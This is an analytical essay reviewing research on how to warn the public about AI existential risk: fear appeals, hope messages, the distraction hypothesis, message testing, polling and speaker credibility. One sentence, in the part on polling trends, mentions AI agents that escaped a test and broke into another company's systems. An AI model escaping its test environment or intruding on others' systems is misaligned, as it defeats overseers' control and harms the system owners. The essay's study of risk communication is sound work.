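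Fear control is hard to tell from ordinary disagreement. A reader who finds a flaw in the risk argument and a reader who can't bear to think about it may both say they don't believe it, so people who worry about superintelligence shouldn't assume that their critics are suppressing fear. Researchers could check by telling some readers about a workable remedy. The existence of a remedy isn't evidence that the danger is real, so it shouldn't change the mind of someone who rejected the argument because of a flaw. If these readers' belief in the danger rose anyway, some of their earlier disbelief was probably a defence against fear.

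### Whether fear appeals work or backfire

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It covers 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. In each sample, researchers compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none.

The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that about 61% of the people who received the frightening message scored above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

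Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average. Messages without any statement about efficacy, which some theorists had expected to do harm, still had a positive effect of 0.21, compared with 0.43 for messages that included one. Some individual studies did find negative effects, such as a 1966 study of 52 smokers in which the effect on behaviour was −1.57. Results also varied between samples far more than chance would explain. Frightening people about AI therefore probably won't backfire in general, but it could with a particular audience.

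In 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, and it's unclear whether the strongest messages frightened people more than the moderate ones did. Still, these results provide no evidence that the most gruesome scenario is the best choice for warning people about AI.

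Messages that stressed only the severity of a threat improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the audience's own susceptibility did change behaviour. Human extinction is an extremely severe threat that would affect every reader, but reading about it may not make people think about their own next ten years.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, write that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and name the avoidance of thoughts about mortality as one of the barriers. In the meta-analysis, however, messages that mentioned death worked about as well as the others. The average effect was slightly negative (−0.11) when a message mentioned death and also asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as fast driving for men proud of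 their driving. This figure comes from 18 samples and could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, it might apply to engineers who take pride in building AI.

### Why the remedy matters

In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) combined 158 comparisons to examine which kind of efficacy information makes fear appeals more effective. The average effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.31. The effect was 0.35 for messages that explained that the recommended action works and 0.18 for messages that did not mention whether it works. Assuring people that they could carry out the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with the assurance and 0.31 without).

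These comparisons are mostly between different studies, so the messages may have differed in other ways. Only one study in the collection varied the two kinds of efficacy independently. If the result is right, a warning about AI should explain how the proposed policy would reduce the danger and spend less time telling readers how easy it is to phone their representative.

Messages that cast doubt on the recommended action did not do significantly worse than messages that did not address its effectiveness. This is mildly encouraging for worriers who don't want to overstate how well their proposals would work, though it is based on only 17 comparisons. Someone can also doubt that governments will agree to a halt but believe that a halt would be effective, and can honestly say so.

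*Threatening communication*, a 2013 meta-analysis with stricter inclusion rules, gives more support to Witte's model. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy did so only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Six studies are too few to settle the matter, but the two sets of findings may be compatible, because a frightening message without a remedy could change what people think or intend without changing what they do.

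*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old debate, recently revived by critics who believe that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Part of the problem is that researchers seldom measure fear. In the 71 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues had measurements of fear, frightening messages raised it by one standard deviation, but changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30 standard deviations. Even in those samples, anger or disgust could have caused some of the persuasion.

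Effects also seem to be smaller on actions than on opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and concludes that fear appeals affect attention and attitudes more than intentions. The only one of these studies to measure behaviour compared flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

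About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín examined concerned health, where readers can usually protect themselves. The topics closest to AI are probably in their category of environmental and social problems, which had an effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar category, but they included attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour. AI warnings will therefore probably work less well than the average fear appeal, especially at getting people to act.

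### An Oxford experiment on AI warnings

A master's student at the University of Oxford tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI itself. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the risks, a more hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed one began with fear and moved to hope. Participants then reported the emotions they had felt while reading and gave their views on AI.

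| Outcome | Effect of the articles | Apparent reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fear article raised it most, then mixed, then hope | Feeling afraid raised ratings, and the fear article's lower credibility reduced them |
| Support for a federal regulator | All three raised it, with no significant difference between them | Fear, credibility and the belief that regulation would work all raised support |
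| Support for a six-month pause | Fear article had the strongest effect | Feeling afraid raised support, and feeling hopeful lowered it |
| Intention to read and talk about AI risk | Fear and hope articles raised it slightly | Any strong feeling, fearful or hopeful, raised it |

Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7, and 9% did so among those who read the fear article. If the four groups were of equal size, that is roughly 6 people compared with 27. With a sample this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 percentage points. The fear article also cut the share who chose 1 to a third of its level in the control group. The groups differed in the same way when participants estimated the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from AI within five and ten years.

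The regulator the student asked about was a federal agency that would oversee AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was highest in the hope group, but the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that hope builds more support than fear. Readers of the hope article found it more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would be effective, but the article didn't seem to work by making them hopeful. Both beliefs were associated with support for the agency, which fits the finding that response efficacy matters.

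Hopeful feelings reduced support for the six-month pause. This reaction can be rational, since there is less need to stop if researchers are already making good progress on safety, as the hope article suggested. Campaigners who describe promising work may therefore weaken the case for a halt, but may do little harm to the case for a regulator.

The mixed article is the closest to how people such as Clark describe their own feelings. Its readers' perceived risk fell between the levels for the other two articles, but this doesn't show whether they felt fear and hope together or whether the hopeful ending had replaced their fear. Calculating each reader's ambivalence from their answers about emotions, with a formula like the Griffin index, could help answer this. An article that began with hope and ended with fear might have had a different effect.

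### Fear and credibility pulling in opposite directions

The experiment suggests that a frightening article can raise perceived risk in one way while lowering it in another. Fear and credibility are possible mediators, meaning steps between a cause (the article) and its effect (the reader's judgement of the risk).

The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose readers of a fear article report 2 points more fear on a seven-point scale than readers of a hope article, and rate their article 1 point lower for credibility. Suppose also that each extra point of fear goes with a rise of 0.4 in perceived risk, and each extra point of credibility with a rise of 0.3.

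| Path (invented numbers) | Difference between articles | Change in perceived risk per point | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | +2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Credibility | −1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | | | +0.1 |
| Total | | | +0.6 |

The fear article raised perceived risk by 0.6 points more than the hope article did. The difference would have been 0.9 points if readers had found both articles equally credible. A writer could try to gain the other 0.3 points by keeping the alarming content and improving the evidence, or by choosing a more trusted speaker, though the choice of speaker can also affect readers in other ways.

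The total of 0.6 is more reliable than its parts because chance decided which article each person read, but not how afraid they felt. People who are anxious about technology in general may feel more fear when they read any article about AI and also rate its risks higher. Suppose that this explains half of the connection between fear and perceived risk, so that a point of fear adds only 0.2. The fear path then contributes 0.4 instead of 0.8, and "everything else" rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The article is just as persuasive, but most of its advantage would come from something other than fear, such as the facts in it.

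Causation may also run in the other direction. A reader who became convinced that AI might kill her would feel afraid, and people tend to find an article credible when they already agree with it. The Oxford results are therefore good evidence of the three articles' effects, but weaker evidence that fear caused them.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down and banning some kinds of it. Trust in government and trust in industry also predicted their answers, but in opposite directions. These findings, too, are only correlations. Distrust of AI companies might lead someone both to think AI is risky and to want it slowed down.

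### What the Oxford experiment leaves open

The student wrote one article for each emotion. The hope article contained information about safety work that was missing from the fear article, so a difference in their effects could come from the information, the emotion or the quality of the writing. Using several articles for each emotion would reduce this problem. Comparisons with the control group are even harder to interpret, because every group except the control group had just read about AI catastrophes.

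She also measured many outcomes and wrote that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. When a researcher runs 20 independent tests and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is about 64%. The rise in perceived risk is less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared on all the measures of existential risk. Small differences, such as in people's intention to read more about AI, are more doubtful. Nobody checked whether participants read more or started any conversations.

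Opinion has also become more alarmed. The student modelled several questions on polls from 2023, and only 2% of the control group called the existential risk extremely high. In September 2026, 17% of respondents to a Politico poll said the destruction of humanity was almost certain. The questions differ, so the gap doesn't measure the change exactly. But an article that startled people a few years ago may now contain little that readers haven't heard.

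The survey at the Harvard book talk had a similar result. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less (a correlation of −0.38). The organisers did not compare a frightening talk with a hopeful one, so the survey does not show how tone affects an audience. Experiments by political scientists at the University of Zurich do not show this either, because they compared headlines about catastrophe with headlines about present harms, which varied the topic rather than the emotion.

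### Lessons from climate messages

Researchers have tested messages about climate change on a much larger scale. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) organised a tournament in 63 countries, comparing many messages and exercises under the same conditions. According to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, participants took part between July 2022 and July 2023. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports the main results, which cover 59,440 people and 11 interventions. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a task connected with planting trees.

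Gloomy material about climate change had very different effects depending on the outcome measured. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports that arousing negative emotions increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, but only by 2.6%. No intervention increased effort on the tree-planting task, and several reduced it, including the gloomy one. The gloomy material also reduced support for climate policies among people sceptical about climate change.

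Sharing takes a few seconds, while the tree-planting task was laborious. One possible explanation for the difference, based on Witte's model, is that people who feel a problem is hopeless may try to relieve their distress instead of working on it. Another is that low spirits could make people less willing to do anything tedious, whatever they think about the climate. The results don't show which is right.

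Hopeful climate messages have not always done better. In another randomised experiment, with 1,654 participants, researchers used AI-generated letters from the future and asked people about two imagined outcomes, one in which society acts on climate change and one in which it doesn't. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports that people who felt more positive about the good future supported climate policy more strongly, while those who felt less negative about the bad future supported it less. Feelings about the good future were linked to support nearly three times as strongly (0.62, compared with −0.22). Yet the messages had no detectable effect on the behaviour the researchers had planned in advance to measure. The link between hope and support may exist because people who already supported climate policy found the good future more attractive.

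The difference between low-effort and high-effort responses probably carries over to AI. Frightening posts about superintelligence may spread widely without producing many volunteers, and campaigners who judge their messages by how often people share them could be misled. The danger of putting sceptics off may carry over too. In the Oxford experiment, the fear article greatly reduced the share of people who saw almost no risk, which is encouraging, but the reported results don't show how people who were already sceptical responded to proposals for a regulator or a pause.

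The lessons about personal action are harder to apply. Someone worried about the climate can reduce emissions a little by flying less or insulating her house. Even for climate change, feedback on personal carbon footprints failed to change behaviour in a later tournament, described in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*.

An ordinary person can do little on her own to make superintelligence less dangerous. Cancelling a chatbot subscription would hardly affect the companies, and she can't protect her family as she could by vaccinating them against a disease. Her options are mostly political, such as voting, writing to a representative, joining a protest or giving money. The problem is response efficacy, because her letter matters only if many other people write one, legislators respond, and the resulting law works. Self-efficacy needn't be a problem, since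 these things are easy enough to do. A message could strengthen response efficacy by naming a particular bill, explaining what it would do and showing that other people already support it.

It may also help to ask for something people can do once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for fear appeals that recommended a single action, such as getting a vaccination, and 0.21 for those that recommended repeated ones, such as regular exercise. Writing a letter before a vote is a single action, but campaigning for years takes repeated effort, which a frightening article is probably not enough to sustain.

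### Hope for a remedy and hope for the benefits

Advocates of more hopeful messages sometimes mean different things by hope. The Oxford hope article described efforts to prevent a catastrophe. One essayist who wants more positive stories about AI suggests describing what success would bring, such as cures for diseases, better harvests, a personal tutor for every student and less suffering for animals. The essayist argues that people work harder for a future they want than against one they fear, and that such descriptions would also attract talented people to safety work.

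Witte's model predicts that describing a remedy will strengthen a warning, because it makes the proposed response look effective. A list of benefits doesn't have this effect unless it's clear that the remedy makes them possible, and it could even weaken the warning. Through the affect heuristic, a reader who has just imagined the end of cancer may think AI is less dangerous. She may also conclude that companies should hurry.

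The essayist cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which health messages about gains, such as the benefits of giving up smoking, did more to encourage prevention than messages about losses. But those gains came from the recommended behaviour, as healthier lungs come from giving up smoking, whereas the cures that AI might bring would not come from regulating it. A comparable text on AI would have to argue that careful development is the way to get the cures, perhaps because a disaster or a public backlash would prevent them.

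The case for fear has a similar weakness. Its supporters can point to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The classic evidence comes from gambles with known odds and modest stakes. Nobody knows the odds for superintelligence, and scope neglect may dull people's feelings about both the possible loss and gain.

An experiment could separate these ideas by giving every group the same description of the danger. One group would read only that, while the others would also read about a remedy, the benefits of AI, or both. If hope works through efficacy, the remedy should increase support for the policy, and the benefits alone should do little. If a pleasant feeling is enough, either addition should increase support. The researchers should ask about fear and hope separately, and end by offering participants a chance to write to a legislator about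 a real bill, so that they can measure action as well as stated support.

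## Extinction compared with nearer harms

People who warn the public about AI can talk about human extinction or about harms that have already begun or seem close, such as job losses, deepfakes and chatbots that harm vulnerable teenagers. Those who argue about which is better often conflate three questions: whether talk of extinction makes people more concerned about extinction, whether it makes them less concerned about present harms, and whether it moves them to act. A headline could alarm readers about extinction without distracting them from other harms, and still not persuade any of them to sign a petition.

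### The distraction hypothesis

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how public debate handles risks, quotes the editorial as an example of a common complaint. The idea behind the complaint is that talk of existential risk diverts attention from the harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

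Hearing about extinction risk could make people care less about present harms such as biased hiring software. It could also lead governments, journalists and funders to spend their limited time and money on extinction risk instead of those harms. Either effect could occur without the other.

Some versions of the hypothesis need several steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from current harms. It suggests a simpler explanation for the first step, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk attracted investment, this wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with current harms.

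### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity distracts individuals from its nearer harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in total. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about the threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

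Participants in the first study rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The third study included all three ratings. Capability was rated from 1 to 5 in the first study, and on both that scale and a scale from 1 to 10 in the third. The other ratings were from 1 to 10. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

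| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (significant) | – | +0.25 (significant); +0.31 on the longer scale |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (significant) | – | +0.12; +0.14 on the longer scale |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

"Significant" here means that the effect passed the usual 5% test after adjusting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

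The headlines raised concern about existential harm slightly. The two significant effects are 6% or 7% of the answer scale's range. The capability question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone could agree that AI might become capable of destroying humanity and still think it never will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first study, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

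If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one of the seven ratings did. In the second study, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). Supporters of the distraction hypothesis could reasonably cite this result. But the larger third study measured impact again and found a slight rise. Based on the reported p-value, the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely.

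*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay by someone who takes existential risk seriously, goes further, arguing that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry about others too. The first study supports this, since the extinction headlines also raised the ratings of immediate harm, but the effect was weaker in the third. CBS News also found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about its other effects, though a general dislike of AI could explain both opinions. The evidence that worry about extinction doesn't distract people from nearer harms is therefore stronger than the evidence that one worry increases another. The essay also notes that Hoes called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so any bias on her part would probably have favoured the opposite finding.

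Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of both about equally. The equal ratings are strange if participants were thinking of everyone's death. They may be another case of scope neglect, or people may have scored immediate harms so high that the scale left little room to rate existential ones higher.

### Distraction in institutions

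The experiments measured individuals' ratings of dangers, so they can't settle whether institutions become distracted. A person can rate every danger 9 out of 10 without neglecting any of them, but a committee that spends its only hearing on extinction can't also use it to discuss bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, draws the same distinction. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms.

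Evidence that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms would have to come from budgets, hearings and news coverage, and it would have to show that attention to present harms fell. Attention to AI as a whole has grown, so extinction could take a larger share of the coverage without present harms getting any less. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

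### A book talk at Harvard

At the Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Kestin and Soares published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped assess his own talk.

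The rise in the median estimate of existential risk, from 50% to 70%, overstates the effect. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
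|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their minds most, though their estimates before the talk were similar to those of people who knew the topic better. They may have found the arguments persuasive, or they may have held their opinions less firmly and been readier to give the answer the speaker seemed to want. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please the speaker but doesn't remove it. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

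Before Soares spoke, 93% of this audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Some people also answered the first survey but not the second. If many of them were unconvinced and left early, the results overstate the effect of the talk.

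A control group, such as a second audience at a talk on bias or job losses, would have shown how much of the rise came from the argument about extinction. It would also have shown whether hearing that argument for an hour makes people care less about other things.

### Vivid and abstract explanations

Vividness, or how easily and strongly a reader can picture something, may also affect concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read a short story about one danger from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics.

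All the stories increased concern, and those about a single victim increased it more. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, with a coefficient of 0.06. Readers also found the single-victim stories more vivid, according to the write-up's text, though one chart's caption says the opposite. Vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in concern but, like fear in the Oxford experiment, it is only a possible cause.

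Most of the stories came from news reports about present harms, but the most compelling one was an invented story about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. A story can therefore be compelling even if the harm it describes hasn't happened yet. Still, a nerve agent is easier to picture than a superintelligence, because it kills in a way readers already understand and they don't have to imagine what a far more intelligent machine would do.

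Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* compared four texts explaining loss of control: a summary of experts' concerns, an explanation of why AI systems might pursue their goals too literally and seek power, an analogy with an eight-year-old, and a story in which humans gradually lose control of AI. Each of 100 Americans read one text and said whether it had made them slightly (1), moderately (2) or much (3) more concerned. The story scored 1.88 on average, the expert summary 1.52, and the two abstract explanations 1.36 and 1.24.

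These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18), since only 25 people read each text. A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. There was no control group, and asking people directly whether a text has changed their minds encourages them to say yes. The story took more than four minutes on average, including the questions, compared with about a minute and a half for the expert summary, so the summary may be the better choice when space is limited.

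### Which dangers people say would move them to act

Concern helps a campaign only if it leads to action. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't report the results. Trippenbach and colleagues studied action more directly, though still by asking people about it. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

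Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random. They chose the most and least compelling message, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. With this method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, people can't rate every message highly. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, and a message they picked as best and worst equally often scored about zero.

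Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well and varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, while people more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

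MaxDiff shows which messages people prefer, but not how many people each message would persuade to act. Suppose 30% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 29% after reading about extinction. Extinction could still come last if most respondents slightly preferred the message about jobs, just as it would if the extinction message persuaded nobody to sign.

The researchers' focus groups revealed a further problem with the jobs result. Participants cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Someone might therefore find the jobs message the most compelling of the four but respond by retraining rather than by taking political action.

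The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are campaigning and policy organisations. They have an interest in showing that the right campaign could mobilise the public. But they also think existential risk is real and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish for such warnings to fail.

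### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers:

- Mortality avoidance. Reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by minimising, avoiding or rejecting the message. The authors expect a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to attract attention and then lose it for this reason.
- Exponential growth bias. People underestimate repeated doubling. Something that doubles every six months becomes about 1,000 times as large in five years, but a person who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first six months would predict 11 times. Forecasts in which AI helps to build better AI may therefore seem unrealistic.
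- Lack of personal reference. People engage more readily with information that they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has experienced a takeover by AI.

The message test shows that people chose other messages, but it can't show that any of these is the cause. The researchers did not measure anxiety about death or how well respondents understood growth, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers operate for AI.

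The scores for the other themes fit the first two barriers poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they scored better than inequality or mental health. The authors think current worries about global security helped. Focus groups discussing children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide and did not avoid the subject, though a theory about people's fear of their own death may not apply here. Growth bias should also weaken warnings about mass unemployment, which depend partly on rapid progress in AI, but the jobs theme scored highest.

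Research on fear appeals also counts against mortality avoidance as a general explanation, as do other studies of opinion about AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of the danger, and in the Harvard study, none of the 15 people with little prior knowledge lowered their estimates. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk, but that claim is far too strong for this evidence.

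Personal reference explains more, since most people have a job or know a child. But most people have also seen inequality, which scored badly. The explanation also needs an exception for nuclear war, because the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion about something few viewers had experienced. The authors argue that people knew the images of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

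There are also simpler explanations. Respondents may have thought extinction unlikely, as both experts and the public did in research the paper cites. People may also think that a petition could protect children from chatbots but could never stop a superintelligence. That would be a problem of response efficacy, the belief that a proposed action would work, and those worried about extinction could address it by proposing a better remedy while still talking about extinction.

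To separate these causes, researchers could write several versions of one extinction message, each with a single change. One might leave out death and describe only a permanent loss of control, another might set the events in the reader's own town, and another might add a specific bill. Researchers could then compare how many readers of each version signed a real petition to see which change helped.

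### Concern and priority

Trippenbach and colleagues also use a June 2025 survey by Seismic of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In it, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In this and other polls, around 60% were also concerned about losing control of AI, so people asked about each danger separately don't seem to worry less about loss of control than about nearer harms.

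Respondents in the five countries nevertheless ranked AI as a whole low in importance, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Wilson cites an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities with a similar contrast. In 2023, 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but 72% worried about AI little or not at all in daily life.

Salience matters because politicians have less reason to act on opinions that don't affect how people vote. When an issue has low salience, lobbyists and officials have more influence over the result. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but these standards may therefore not become law if few of those supporters care much about them.

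The paper also uses Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk, but even then they were very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news about the suicide of a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot. The timing suggests that a single death raised interest in regulation more than the warnings had. But search figures are volatile, as the paper acknowledges, and people who have already made up their minds about extinction have no need to search for it.

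### Whether concern about extinction was growing

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. Polls by YouGov are a good check, because they repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race:

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
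| November 2023 | 43% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The April 2023 figure is from a YouGov poll of more than 20,000 people, and the next is from YouGov (2023). The last two are from YouGov (2025), which describes the change between them as an increase. Over the whole period, however, concern fell and then partly recovered, so the paper's claim was fair when it was made.

It is out of date, at least for liberals, whose concern rose sharply in YouGov polls between 2023 and 2026. Concern among conservatives hardly changed, so overall concern must have risen unless people who are neither liberal nor conservative became much less worried. The large majorities in the Quinnipiac and Politico polls of September 2026 are consistent with a rise, but their questions were different, so they can't show a trend.

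Warnings about extinction may not have caused the rise. The public had also heard about AI agents that escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, and Pew Research Center reports that worry about job losses was growing too. Still, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be noise.

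None of these questions asked people to rank AI against the cost of living or health care, so concern about extinction may have grown a good deal without influencing votes much more than before.

### From nearer harms to loss of control

Even if threats to jobs and children move people most, a campaign about them could lead to laws that don't reduce the risk of extinction. A campaign about jobs might produce retraining schemes, severance pay or a tax on automation, none of which would make a superintelligence easier to control.

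Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the public sees AI as a set of connected problems, and that pressure over one can lead to rules that cover others. Concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental agenda. In the same way, they argue, anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules and institutions against catastrophic risks.

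The authors don't claim this would happen by itself. A campaign could stall at age limits and parental controls, which might satisfy the public without giving regulators any new ability to oversee powerful systems. It could also lead opponents to dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. The authors therefore want campaigners to deliberately link each nearer harm to broader rules.

Their example fits harm to children better than job loss, the theme with the highest score. A chatbot that harms a teenager is a faulty product, and product safety laws already involve testing and liability. An AI system that replaces an accountant may be working as its makers intended, so a safety test would find nothing wrong with it. A jobs campaign might still help indirectly if it made replacing workers less profitable, because companies would have less reason to build more capable systems.

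Tests before release also leave a gap, since a company could lose control of a system it had only used internally. Audits and whistleblower protection cover that case better, and extending an agency that already employs engineers and can demand documents would be easier than creating a new one. But the environmental agenda took decades to form, and many people who worry about superintelligence expect it much sooner.

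## Who gives the warning and what audiences think they want

People who hear a warning about superintelligence also judge the person giving it. Persuasion researchers usually divide a speaker's credibility into expertise, which means being in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness, which means being willing to report it honestly. A speaker can have either one without the other. For example, a doctor who takes money from a drug company may have expertise but lack trustworthiness.

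AI developers have seen systems that nobody outside their companies has, so they seem well placed to know how dangerous the technology is. They also own shares in those companies, which gives listeners a reason to doubt them. A warning is more convincing when it hurts whoever gives it, as when a car maker recalls its own cars. A developer's warning is therefore more convincing if alarm about AI costs the company money than if it brings money in.

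Suppose a listener puts the chance that superintelligence is very dangerous at 10%. A researcher with nothing to gain would warn her in 80% of cases if the danger were real and in 10% if it were not. In 100 imagined worlds, she would hear 8 true warnings and 9 false ones, so a warning should raise her estimate to 8 in 17, or 47%. Now suppose a chief executive who profits from alarm would warn her in 90% of cases if the danger were real and in 60% if it were not. She would hear 9 true warnings and 54 false ones, so his warning should raise her estimate only to 14%. The executive's interest makes his warning weaker evidence, but it gives her no reason to lower her estimate below 10%.

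Developers' expertise is also open to question, because training AI models gives them no practice at forecasting human extinction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. An audience that wants to defer to experts therefore has to decide which experts to trust.

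### The warnings of September 2026

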